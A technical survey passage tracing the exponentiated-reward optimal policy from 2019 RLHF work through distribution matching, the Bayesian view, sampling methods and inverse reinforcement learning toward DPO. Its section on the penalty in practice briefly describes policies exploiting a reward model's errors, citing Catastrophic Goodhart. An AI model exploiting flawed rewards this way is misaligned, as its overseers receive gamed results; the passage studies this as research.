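The formula for the optimal policy appears in the 2019 RLHF paper. In the experiment with the automatic classifier, the reward was a known function $r_s$, and Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know how close PPO came to the best possible result. They state, without a proof or a citation, that

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r_s(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To estimate the reward of this policy, they sampled many continuations from ρ and weighted each by $e^{r_s/\beta}$. After PPO training on two million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, a 124-million-parameter model was still well short of the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap.

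They could make this comparison only at moderate KL divergences, because larger ones needed too many samples. At a divergence of 10 nats, a typical answer from the optimal policy is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable as under the original model, so finding even one such answer takes roughly that many samples from the original model.

Stiennon and colleagues give the penalized reward when describing their method but do not derive the optimal policy there. The 2019 paper therefore came closer to DPO mathematically, although its labelers chose among four answers instead of two. Its reward-model loss depends only on differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so writing each reward in terms of the optimal policy would have cancelled Z(x) and made it possible to train the policy directly on the labelers' choices.

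Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine the policy and the reward model in one network, with a shared body and separate outputs. They hoped that the reward model would then keep up with the policy and be harder to exploit. This failed because they had at most 60,000 labeled examples for the reward but two million sampled answers for the policy, and training long enough on the labels caused overfitting. DPO, by contrast, has no separate reward output and computes the reward from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to an answer.

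## Distribution matching and the Bayesian reading, 2019 to 2023

Ziegler and colleagues used the formula for the optimal policy only to check how close PPO had come to that policy. From 2019, researchers at Naver Labs Europe used such formulas to define the distribution they wanted a language model to have, then trained the model to match it. In 2022 Tomasz Korbak, a former intern at the lab, and two co-authors argued that RLHF also trains a model to match a target distribution, and that this target is a Bayesian posterior.

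### From a scoring function to a policy

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, trained an ordinary sequence model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and multiplied its probabilities by a correction:

$$P(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(\lambda \cdot \phi(y)\big).$$

The vector φ(y) lists features of the whole sequence y, such as whether it contains a certain pattern, and λ gives each feature a weight. P is an energy-based model, meaning it gives every sequence a nonnegative score, but the scores need not add up to one. Dividing them by their total Z gives a distribution p, which is the exponentiated-reward policy with $\lambda\cdot\phi(y)$ in place of r/β.

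Training has two stages. The first fits λ by maximum likelihood, raising the weight of any feature that is more common in the training data than under p. The second trains a new policy $\pi_\theta$ to approximate p, because P can only score finished sequences, not generate them. Parshakova and colleagues point out that using P as a reward would concentrate the policy on a few sequences, so they instead minimize the cross-entropy $-\sum_y p(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. AWR uses the same direction of the divergence.

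They tested the method on random 30-bit strings that all contained a fixed pattern. With 500 training strings, the final policy produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the original model, and its cross-entropy on new strings was 24 percent lower. With 20,000 strings, the original model had already learned the pattern, so there was almost nothing to gain. The test was easy because one of the features recorded whether the pattern was present.

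### The distributional policy gradient

The algorithm for the second stage is the distributional policy gradient (DPG). The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

an average over samples from p, which are not available. DPG therefore samples from another distribution q, the proposal, and corrects for the difference. This technique is called importance sampling. Multiplying and dividing by q(y), and writing p as P/Z, gives

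$$-\frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[ \frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \right].$$

Each sampled sequence then changes the parameters by an amount proportional to $\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$. The factor 1/Z is the same for every sequence and affects only the size of the steps, so the algorithm leaves it out.

If the proposal q is the reference model, the weight P/q is exp(r/β), and DPG is weighted regression. When DPG replaces q with the improved policy, it adjusts the weights so that the target stays the same. Reward-weighted regression and MPO instead use the improved policy as their new reference, which changes their target.

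Parshakova and colleagues first tried sampling from the policy itself at every step, but training had difficulty converging. They had more success with a fixed proposal, which they replaced only when the policy did better on held-out data. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had no such data, so they replaced q whenever the policy's estimated divergence from p was smaller. The divergence is

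$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = -\log Z + \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[ \frac{P(y)}{q(y)} \log \frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} \right],$$

and it requires an estimate of Z. Importance sampling provides one from the same samples:

$$Z = \sum_y q(y)\, \frac{P(y)}{q(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

Each round of training gives a new estimate, the average of P/q over that round's samples. These estimates are unbiased for any q that can produce every sequence in the target, so Khalifa and colleagues could keep a running average throughout training.

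In the three-output example with β = 1, sampling from the reference policy gives weights of 1, 2.718 and 7.389, whose average under that policy is Z = 2.793. If the proposal had already reached the target, every weight would be 2.793 and a single sample would be enough. The estimate therefore improves as training brings the proposal closer to the target. The decision to replace q does not require Z, because subtracting the divergence for q from the one for $\pi_\theta$ leaves an average multiplied by 1/Z, which does not affect the sign.

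Adapting the proposal made training faster. Khalifa and colleagues compared words that appeared in about one in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of GPT-2's texts, and the speedup was larger for rarer words. Their models generated text without a prompt, so they had only one Z to estimate. When a model takes prompts, each prompt has its own Z(x). Korbak later extended DPG to translation, summarization and code generation.

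### Constraints instead of rewards

Khalifa and colleagues called their approach generation with distributional control (GDC). The user gives no reward, only the average values that certain features should have. For example, every text should be about sports, and half the texts should mention a woman. Among all distributions that satisfy these constraints, GDC chooses the one with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model. The solution again has the form

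$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(y)\Big),$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier for one constraint. REPS limits the divergence and maximizes the reward. GDC fixes the average features and minimizes the divergence, which leads to the same family of distributions. To find λ, it samples texts from the pretrained model, weights them by $\exp(\lambda\cdot\phi)$, and adjusts λ until the weighted averages match the constraints.

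One of the experiments used a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4 percent of them about women. To reach 50 percent, the formula multiplies the weight of biographies about women, relative to the rest, by 0.926/0.074, or 12.5, so λ = ln 12.5 = 2.53. The relative probabilities of biographies within each group don't change. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of only 0.65 nats from the original.

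If every text must pass a test, λ grows without limit and the target becomes the pretrained model with all failing texts removed. KL-regularized reward maximization never quite reaches this target, because some failures remain for any positive β. Suppose one in a thousand of the pretrained model's texts contains a required word, and the reward is 1 for those texts and 0 for the rest. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the word in 96 percent of its texts.

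### Results with GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments in which every text had to satisfy one requirement. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list, and four required a classifier to give the text a certain label, such as "very positive". They compared GDC with three alternatives. Two used the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, one with a reward for meeting the requirement and the other with the score P(y) as the reward. The third was PPO with the KL penalty from Ziegler and colleagues.

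REINFORCE satisfied the requirements quickly but produced repetitive text such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". With P as the reward, it generated the same sentence all 10,000 times in the "very positive" experiment. PPO with the KL penalty satisfied the requirements slightly more often than GDC on average, but it was less stable and its texts were less varied. In the "very positive" experiment, two sentences made up 80 percent of PPO's output.

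The KL-regularized objective cannot have caused this last result. With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every text with reward 1 by the same factor, so these texts keep their original proportions at any β. PPO failed to find this optimum, and the penalty did not prevent collapse in practice.

GDC stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity overall, but many of its texts still failed the requirement when training stopped after 30,000 steps. To see whether DPG caused these failures, Khalifa and colleagues drew a million samples from GPT-2 and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They then trained a model on these texts with ordinary supervised learning, holding out 500 for validation. The model with the lowest validation loss used the word in only 56 percent of its texts. Further training raised that share but led to overfitting, which suggests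 that a network has difficulty learning the target distribution even from exact samples.

The biography model also fell short. The share of women rose from 7.4 percent to about 36 percent, against a target of 50. In another experiment, the targets were 40 percent each for science and art and 10 percent each for business and sports. Science rose from 1.5 to about 20 percent and art from about 10 to 32 percent, while sports fell from 19.5 to 11.9 percent and business ended at 10.2 percent. Some of the shortfall may come from the first stage, which stopped adjusting λ once the squared error was below 0.01. With a single constraint of 50 percent women, that allows a target distribution with just over 40 percent.

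### Rewards and targets

In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved that maximizing the KL-regularized objective is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Their proof gives, for language models, the same rewriting of the objective as a KL divergence shown at the start of this report. RLHF is therefore a form of distribution matching, but it puts the policy first in the divergence, whereas DPG puts the target first.

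The reverse does not hold. DPG's update looks like REINFORCE with the reward $P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, but the average of that reward is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = Z$$

for every policy that can produce all the sequences in the target. There is nothing to maximize. An ordinary policy gradient treats the reward as fixed, whereas this one changes with the policy, and the full gradient contains a second term that cancels the update exactly. The KL penalty in RLHF also changes with the policy, but there the additional term averages to zero. This is why standard reinforcement learning algorithms can optimize it.

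The comparison also suggested an improvement. Reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. For DPG the natural baseline is the average reward, Z, which turns the update into

$$\Big[ \frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - Z \Big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

When the policy equals the target, the bracketed term is zero for every sequence, so the parameters stop changing. Without the baseline, the updates would cancel only on average. In experiments on topic, sentiment and gender, the baseline improved constraint satisfaction, sample efficiency and stability with small batches.

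RLHF's target has the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, which can represent any positive distribution $P$ by setting $r = \beta\log(P/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Korbak's thesis describes distribution matching as strictly more general than RLHF because RLHF's target must have this form, but even the gender constraint corresponds to an ordinary reward, a bonus of $2.53\beta$ for each biography of a woman. Distribution matching adds a way to calculate that bonus from the desired percentage, and the freedom to choose the direction of the divergence.

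### The optimum as a posterior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reinterprets the formula as a Bayesian update, which multiplies a prior distribution by the probability of the evidence under each possibility. Here the prior is the pretrained model, and the evidence is that the text is good.

To make this precise, they introduce a binary variable O, with O = 1 meaning "optimal", and set β = 1. The rewards must be zero or negative, so that $\exp(r(y))$ can be a probability:

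$$p(O=1\,|\,y) = e^{r(y)}.$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each text, given that it is optimal:

$$p(y\,|\,O=1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')}} = \pi^*(y).$$

If r(y) is the log probability that the text y is inoffensive, then $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the pretrained model's inoffensive texts. The partition function is the probability that a text sampled from that model is inoffensive.

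The earlier three-output example had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting 2 from each gives −2, −1 and 0, and exponentiating these gives 0.135, 0.368 and 1 as the outputs' probabilities of being optimal. Multiplying each by its prior probability and adding the products gives 0.378. Dividing each product by this total gives the same optimal policy as before.

The training objective also has a Bayesian counterpart. For any policy π, the logarithm of the probability of the evidence has a lower bound,

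$$\log p(O=1) = \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)}}{\pi(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Statisticians call this the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It equals the KL-regularized objective, and its gap from the true value is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Raising the bound by adjusting the parameters of π is called variational inference. Reward-weighted regression uses the same inequality, but its prior is the current policy, which changes after each round.

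When β is not 1, the evidence counts 1/β times. At β = 0.1, the posterior is the same as after ten independent judgments that a text is good, each with probability $e^{r(y)}$. Bayes' rule gives no reason to count the evidence ten times rather than five. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings, and the NeurIPS paper on distribution matching had already described β as a "hyperparameter without a clear meaning".

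### Control as inference

The variable O comes from a framework called control as inference, which Sergey Levine reviewed in a 2018 tutorial. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) trace the framework to Dayan and Hinton's 1997 paper and to work by Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey in 2006. The framework describes an agent, its environment and its preferences in a single probabilistic model. One assumes that the agent behaves optimally, then infers which actions it must have taken.

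For a sequence of decisions, the central quantity is the probability that everything will turn out well from the present state s if the agent keeps following the reference policy. It is the average of exp(future reward/β), and its logarithm is the "soft" value function:

$$V(s) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[ \exp(\text{future reward}/\beta) \,\big|\, s \big].$$

Todorov's z is the same average, with costs instead of rewards. Sequence Tutor's rule for choosing the next token is also based on V.

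*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) had already used such a value function to define an energy-based policy for continuous actions. A separate network learned to sample from that policy. Korbak and colleagues applied the framework to whole texts and a pretrained prior. Their mathematics was therefore not new, and they presented the Bayesian reading as an "underappreciated perspective" on a method already in use.

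### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

Korbak and colleagues went further, using this reading to argue that reinforcement learning is not an adequate formal framework for training language models on preferences. A language model is supposed to produce a range of texts, but maximizing reward alone produces a policy that always gives the highest-scoring one.

One objection is that tasks such as translation and summarization call for a single best answer. One reply is that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable answer is often poor. Methods that compare many sampled translations or chains of reasoning can do better.

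Their main argument is a "double dissociation". Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty produces degenerate text, while GDC works well by minimizing a KL divergence without being reinforcement learning. They conclude that minimizing the divergence accounts for the success of RLHF. One can still describe RLHF as reinforcement learning by treating the penalty as part of the reward, but this doesn't explain why the reward should have that form.

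The GPT-2 experiments support part of this argument. REINFORCE with P as the reward collapsed to one sentence even though that reward took the pretrained model's probabilities into account, so adding a fixed measure of fluency to the reward is not enough. But PPO collapsed almost as badly with an objective equivalent to divergence minimization, which counts against the argument because the right target did not ensure that training would reach it.

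The argument also depends on too narrow a meaning of "reinforcement learning". REPS, MPO and the algorithms that Neu and colleagues classified all use entropy or KL terms, and their developers regarded them as reinforcement learning. The double dissociation shows that unregularized reward maximization poorly describes what developers want from a language model, but not that the regularized version falls outside the field. The optimum is the same whether or not it is described as the result of reinforcement learning.

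The more useful part of the proposal is its separation of modelling (choosing the target distribution) from inference (finding a way to sample from it or approximate it). The target doesn't have to come from an exponentiated reward. If a chatbot must never swear, one can remove every answer that contains a swear word and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as in GDC. (The paper's definition of this filter is printed the wrong way round and would keep only the answers with swear words.) If the resulting chatbot behaves badly, the target may be wrong or training may have failed to reach it, and these problems need different remedies.

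*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, also makes this distinction. It states the form of the optimal policy in a theorem and describes PPO as one approximate way to optimize the objective.

### What the penalty does in practice

Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed the Bayesian argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) while considering whether RLHF makes a model behave like the pretrained model conditioned on some observation. If the theory held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to ensure this. But they noted that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen divergence. In results they cite, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but not the true reward.

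The theory predicts the higher score, since the exponentiated-reward policy has the highest average reward of any policy at the same divergence. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the two procedures must be learning different policies, so the result doesn't settle whether RLHF acts like conditioning. They also regard early stopping as an implicit form of KL regularization. Still, the result weakens the practical case for reaching the exact optimum, because a policy closer to the optimum for an imperfect reward was no better by the standard that mattered.

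*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) offers a further argument that KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF works with flawed rewards. If a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, a policy can exploit them without moving far from the reference. For example, suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1 percent of the time gains 10 points of average reward, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats. Open-source reward models do not seem to produce such extreme scores, which suggests that their errors are moderate.

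The penalty does not guarantee variety either. The optimal policy keeps the original proportions of two answers with equal rewards, but if one scores one point higher, its relative probability rises by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Even the optimal policy can therefore lose almost all of the original variety, and poor optimization can remove still more, as the two repeated "very positive" sentences show.

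Korbak and colleagues acknowledged another gap between the theory and practice. In an RLHF experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. They said that the Bayesian view had yet to explain this. The closed form does give the same relation for small departures from the reference. When β is large, the gain in reward is about Var(r)/β and the divergence is about Var(r)/2β², where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. Together these give

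$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{2\, \mathrm{Var}(r)\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

In the three-output example with β = 1, the formula predicts a gain of 0.63, and the true gain is 0.65. But it compares optimal policies at different values of β. A training run with one β passes through policies that are not optimal for any β, so the observed pattern still needs a separate explanation.

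### Sampling from the optimum without retraining

If the target is a posterior, one can sample from it without training. The simplest way is rejection sampling, which draws answers from the reference model and keeps each with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The answers it keeps follow the optimal policy exactly. In the three-output example with β = 1, it keeps 37.8 percent of the answers. This proportion cannot exceed exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence of the optimum from the reference, so large divergences make the method impractical, just as they limited Ziegler and colleagues' comparison with the optimum.

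Other methods search more efficiently. *Mix and Match* (2022) adds a language model's scores to those of models that measure the desired attributes, then samples text from the combined distribution without training a new model. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) takes a similar approach to controlled generation. Both use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which changes a text repeatedly until the distribution of the resulting samples approaches the target. Khalifa and colleagues had also considered such methods, but warned that they can be extremely slow and that it is hard to tell when they have converged.

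Hwang and colleagues used the equivalence to improve AI agents whose underlying models are available only through a paid interface. A user of such a model cannot change its parameters or, in general, see its full probabilities. Their method, Agentic Monte Carlo (AMC), runs several copies of the agent in parallel and gives each a weight. When a copy moves from state $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, its weight is multiplied by

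$$\exp\!\Big( V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) + \frac{r(s_{t-1})}{\beta} \Big).$$

At chosen points, the algorithm discards copies with low weights and duplicates those with high weights. Over a complete run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving exp(total reward/β) up to a constant factor. As the number of copies grows, the weighted runs approach samples from the optimal policy.

Computing V exactly would require many simulated continuations from every state, so Hwang and colleagues trained a small language model on earlier runs of the unmodified agent to predict the remaining reward. They tested AMC with 15 copies on online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The scores below are averages over three trials. "Best of 15" runs 15 independent copies and keeps the one with the highest reward.

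| Task | Agent's model | Single run | Best of 15 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
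| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single run comes from having 15 attempts. AMC adds to it in every case except the last. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already so good at TextCraft that its runs varied too little for the value model to learn from, and that AMC sometimes discarded promising attempts.

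On SciWorld, a small Qwen model with AMC needed 25 copies to outperform the same model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike AMC, changes the model's parameters. The GRPO scores came from another research group.

In these tests AMC also kept the highest-reward run rather than drawing one from the optimal policy. The results show that the value model is useful for guiding search, but they are weaker evidence of how accurately AMC samples the posterior.

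The posterior over complete runs also reweights chance events in the environment. Suppose an agent has only one possible action, followed by a fair coin flip that earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails. At β = 1, the posterior gives heads a probability of 73 percent, although no policy can influence the coin. AMC can repeat the run in a simulator and keep the heads, but an agent acting in the world usually has only one attempt.

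### The reward as a given

All of these inference methods require a known reward. Korbak and colleagues say that they took the RLHF reward model as given and examined only how the policy is trained. They list the problems this leaves out. Policies can exploit a reward model's errors, and the people who supply the comparisons may not represent the wider population. Those people also disagree. Agreement rates were 68 percent in Stiennon and colleagues' work and 72 percent in Ouyang and colleagues'.

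The 2022 paper gave the formula for the optimal policy, proved it, and described how RLHF learns from pairs of texts. It did not solve the formula for the reward or substitute the result into the loss for those pairs.

The 2019 work came closer to DPO in one respect, because its first stage learned the scoring function from data, though the data were examples of the desired sequences rather than comparisons. Parshakova and colleagues likened this stage to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, and the second stage to ordinary reinforcement learning. They advised against merging the two stages into one direct algorithm, as DPO later did, saying that such an algorithm "would only blur the true nature of the problem".

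## Earlier work that recovered rewards from policies, 1993 to 2023

Economists, control theorists and robotics researchers inferred rewards from behaviour long before 2023. The exponentiated-reward policy makes this possible because comparing two outputs for the same prompt eliminates the partition function:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1|x) \,/\, \pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}.$$

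Anyone who knows how often an optimal policy makes each choice can work out the differences in reward between choices. Earlier researchers applied versions of this relation to people's own decisions, expert demonstrations and measured rewards. DPO applies it to human preferences between two answers.

### Choices, moves and routes

In economics, V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993) inferred values from choices in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*. They studied people who make repeated decisions, each of which affects their later options. Let $v_j(s)$ be the value of option j in situation s, including its expected consequences. People also have reasons that an economist cannot observe, and the model treats these as random. If they follow a standard bell-shaped distribution known as type I extreme value, the choice probabilities satisfy

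$$p(j|s) = \frac{e^{v_j(s)}}{\sum_k e^{v_k(s)}}, \qquad \log \frac{p(j|s)}{p(k|s)} = v_j(s) - v_k(s).$$

Estimating such a model had usually required solving a person's whole planning problem again for every trial setting of the parameters. Hotz and Miller instead estimated the choice probabilities from observed frequencies and calculated the values from them. They applied the method to couples' contraceptive choices, using data from the National Fertility Survey.

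Hotz and Miller's log-ratio has no reference policy, which amounts to a uniform one with β = 1. Their model describes the policy of the people making the choices, whereas DPO involves two separate distributions. Human labelers choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, which is the two-option case of Hotz and Miller's formula, and the language model is the policy whose log-ratios supply the rewards.

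A reference policy does appear in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010). Todorov's 2006 method calculates the best controls from known costs, and this paper reverses the calculation. Given observed moves from states i to states j, it looks for the values v that make those moves most probable:

$$\max_v \sum_{(i,j)} \Big[ -v(j) - \log \sum_k p(k|i)\, e^{-v(k)} \Big].$$

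The bracket is the log-ratio of controlled to passive probabilities, so maximizing its sum is ordinary maximum likelihood. The problem is concave, and solving it doesn't require computing an optimal controller. The Bellman equation then gives the cost of each state, $q(i) = v(i) + \log \sum_k p(k|i)e^{-v(k)}$.

In the earlier example with one ordinary state and one final state, an observer who knows only that the controller moves to the final state with probability 0.816 can recover the step cost. Without control, moving and staying each have probability 0.5, so the log-ratios are 0.490 for moving and −1.000 for staying. The final state has value zero, so the log partition function is −0.490 and the value of the ordinary state is 1.490. Adding these two numbers gives the original step cost of 1.

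DPO uses the same inversion, and in both methods it lets a likelihood fit replace a separate control problem. But Dvijotham and Todorov fitted it to the moves of an agent that was already optimal, in simulated problems where each state has few successors and the sum over k is easy to calculate. DPO learns from judgments about answers that a suboptimal model produced, and comparing those answers removes a sum that is too hard to calculate.

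Two years earlier, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008) had modelled entire paths. In a deterministic environment, its distribution is

$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)},$$

where f(τ) lists features of path τ and θ gives their weights. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS records of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh by adjusting θ until the model's average features matched those of the drivers' routes. The reward is an explicit function of the features here, and the policy follows from it. DPO trains the policy and obtains the reward from it.

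*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the optimum of the KL-regularized objective to the 2008 paper. This is somewhat generous, since the 2008 formula has no pretrained reference policy.

### Classifiers built from a policy

Generative adversarial networks train a generator against a discriminator, which is a classifier that tries to distinguish the generator's samples from real data. Chelsea Finn, Paul Christiano, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine (2016) connected this method with inverse reinforcement learning in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. Their discriminator contains the policy's own probability q(τ) for a trajectory:

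$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}/Z}{e^{r(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}, \qquad \log \frac{D(\tau)}{1-D(\tau)} = r(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau).$$

Training the discriminator to distinguish expert trajectories from the policy's samples fits both r and Z. When the policy reaches the optimum for r, the log-odds are zero for every trajectory, so the discriminator assigns probability 1/2 to each. Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for r gives the inversion with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

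The paper is theoretical and fits no data. It keeps the reward as a separate function, and its method would learn from demonstrations, not preferences. Christiano later co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 OpenAI papers on RLHF, and Finn co-wrote the DPO paper.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) made the discriminator practical by applying it to single steps. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018), the discriminator is

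$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor. At the solution, f equals the log-probability of the action under the expert policy. Hence $g(s) = \log \pi^*(a|s) + h(s) - \gamma h(s')$, which is again a reward calculated from a policy, with h as the value function.

Fu and colleagues trained on demonstrations from simulated control tasks. They separated g from h so that the reward would still be useful when the environment changed. AIRL has no fixed reference policy and needs reinforcement learning to improve the policy after each discriminator update. The AIRL and DPO papers have no authors in common.

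Adversarial soft advantage fitting (ASAF), which Paul Barde and colleagues published in 2020, removed that reinforcement learning stage. As Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, describe it, the discriminator has a fixed form, a ratio of expert and learner densities. Its log-odds are

$$\log \pi_\theta(\tau) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau).$$

Only $\pi_\theta$ changes while the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from those of $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Once the discriminator has learned this, $\pi_\theta$ is the expert's policy and needs no further training.

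Like ASAF, DPO passes log-ratios of a trainable policy to a fixed one through the logistic function. But ASAF classifies one trajectory at a time by its origin and replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ after each round. DPO takes the difference between the log-ratios of two answers to the same prompt, and the label records which answer a person preferred.

### IQ-Learn

Garg and colleagues wanted to avoid adversarial training, which is often unstable. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, represents both the policy and the reward with a single Q-function. For actions that one can list,

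$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The last equation is the ordinary rule for calculating Q from r, solved for r. Garg and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. They could therefore replace a search over rewards and policies with a search over Q alone:

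$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

The expert's data are state-action sequences, $s_0$ is the starting state, and φ is a concave function. A common choice, $\phi(x) = x - x^2/4\alpha$, discourages very large rewards.

In a problem with only one decision, γ is zero. If φ(x) = x as well, the objective becomes the expert's average Q − V, which is the average of log π(a|s), so IQ-Learn reduces to supervised imitation. The inversion is useful for demonstrations mainly because it accounts for what happens after each action. When a language model is trained on demonstrations with one complete answer per prompt, the same substitution would add nothing to supervised imitation unless φ penalized the rewards.

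On the simulated control task Humanoid, the method scored 5,227 from one demonstration, close to the expert's 5,313. The best of the three competing methods scored 645. The method also came within 8 percent of the expert on the other four MuJoCo tasks. On Hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards.

Garg and colleagues warn that the rewards IQ-Learn recovers depend on the environment's dynamics, so one cannot simply reuse them elsewhere. Stefano Ermon, the paper's last author, also co-wrote the DPO paper, so he had already worked on replacing a reward with another learned function two years before DPO.

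### The one-step path consistency identity

In 2017, researchers at Google Brain turned the inversion into a training loss for cases in which the rewards are known. To derive it for one decision, take the logarithm of the exponentiated-reward policy, multiply by β and move every term to one side:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - V(x) = 0, \qquad V(x) = \beta \log Z(x).$$

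V(x) is the maximum of the KL-regularized objective. Every output's penalized reward equals V(x) under the optimal policy, as in the earlier RLHF example.

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the one-step result with a uniform reference, along with its converse. The same argument works for any reference policy. Suppose that some probability distribution π and some number v satisfy $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - v = 0$ for every output. Solving for π gives

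$$\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{(r(x,y)-v)/\beta}.$$

These probabilities must add up to one, so $e^{-v/\beta} Z(x) = 1$ and $v = \beta \log Z(x)$. The policy is then $\pi^*$. A policy therefore meets the condition for all outputs exactly when it solves the original problem.

Nachum and colleagues say that earlier papers on softmax values stopped short of stating such a relation for all actions. But Todorov's 2006 equations, with the reference policy included, already imply it. Combining his formula for the best log-ratio with the Bellman equation gives

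$$v(i) = q(i) + \log \frac{p^*(j|i)}{p(j|i)} + v(j)$$

for every possible move from i to j. What the Google Brain paper added was a way to train neural networks on the relation.

### Path consistency learning

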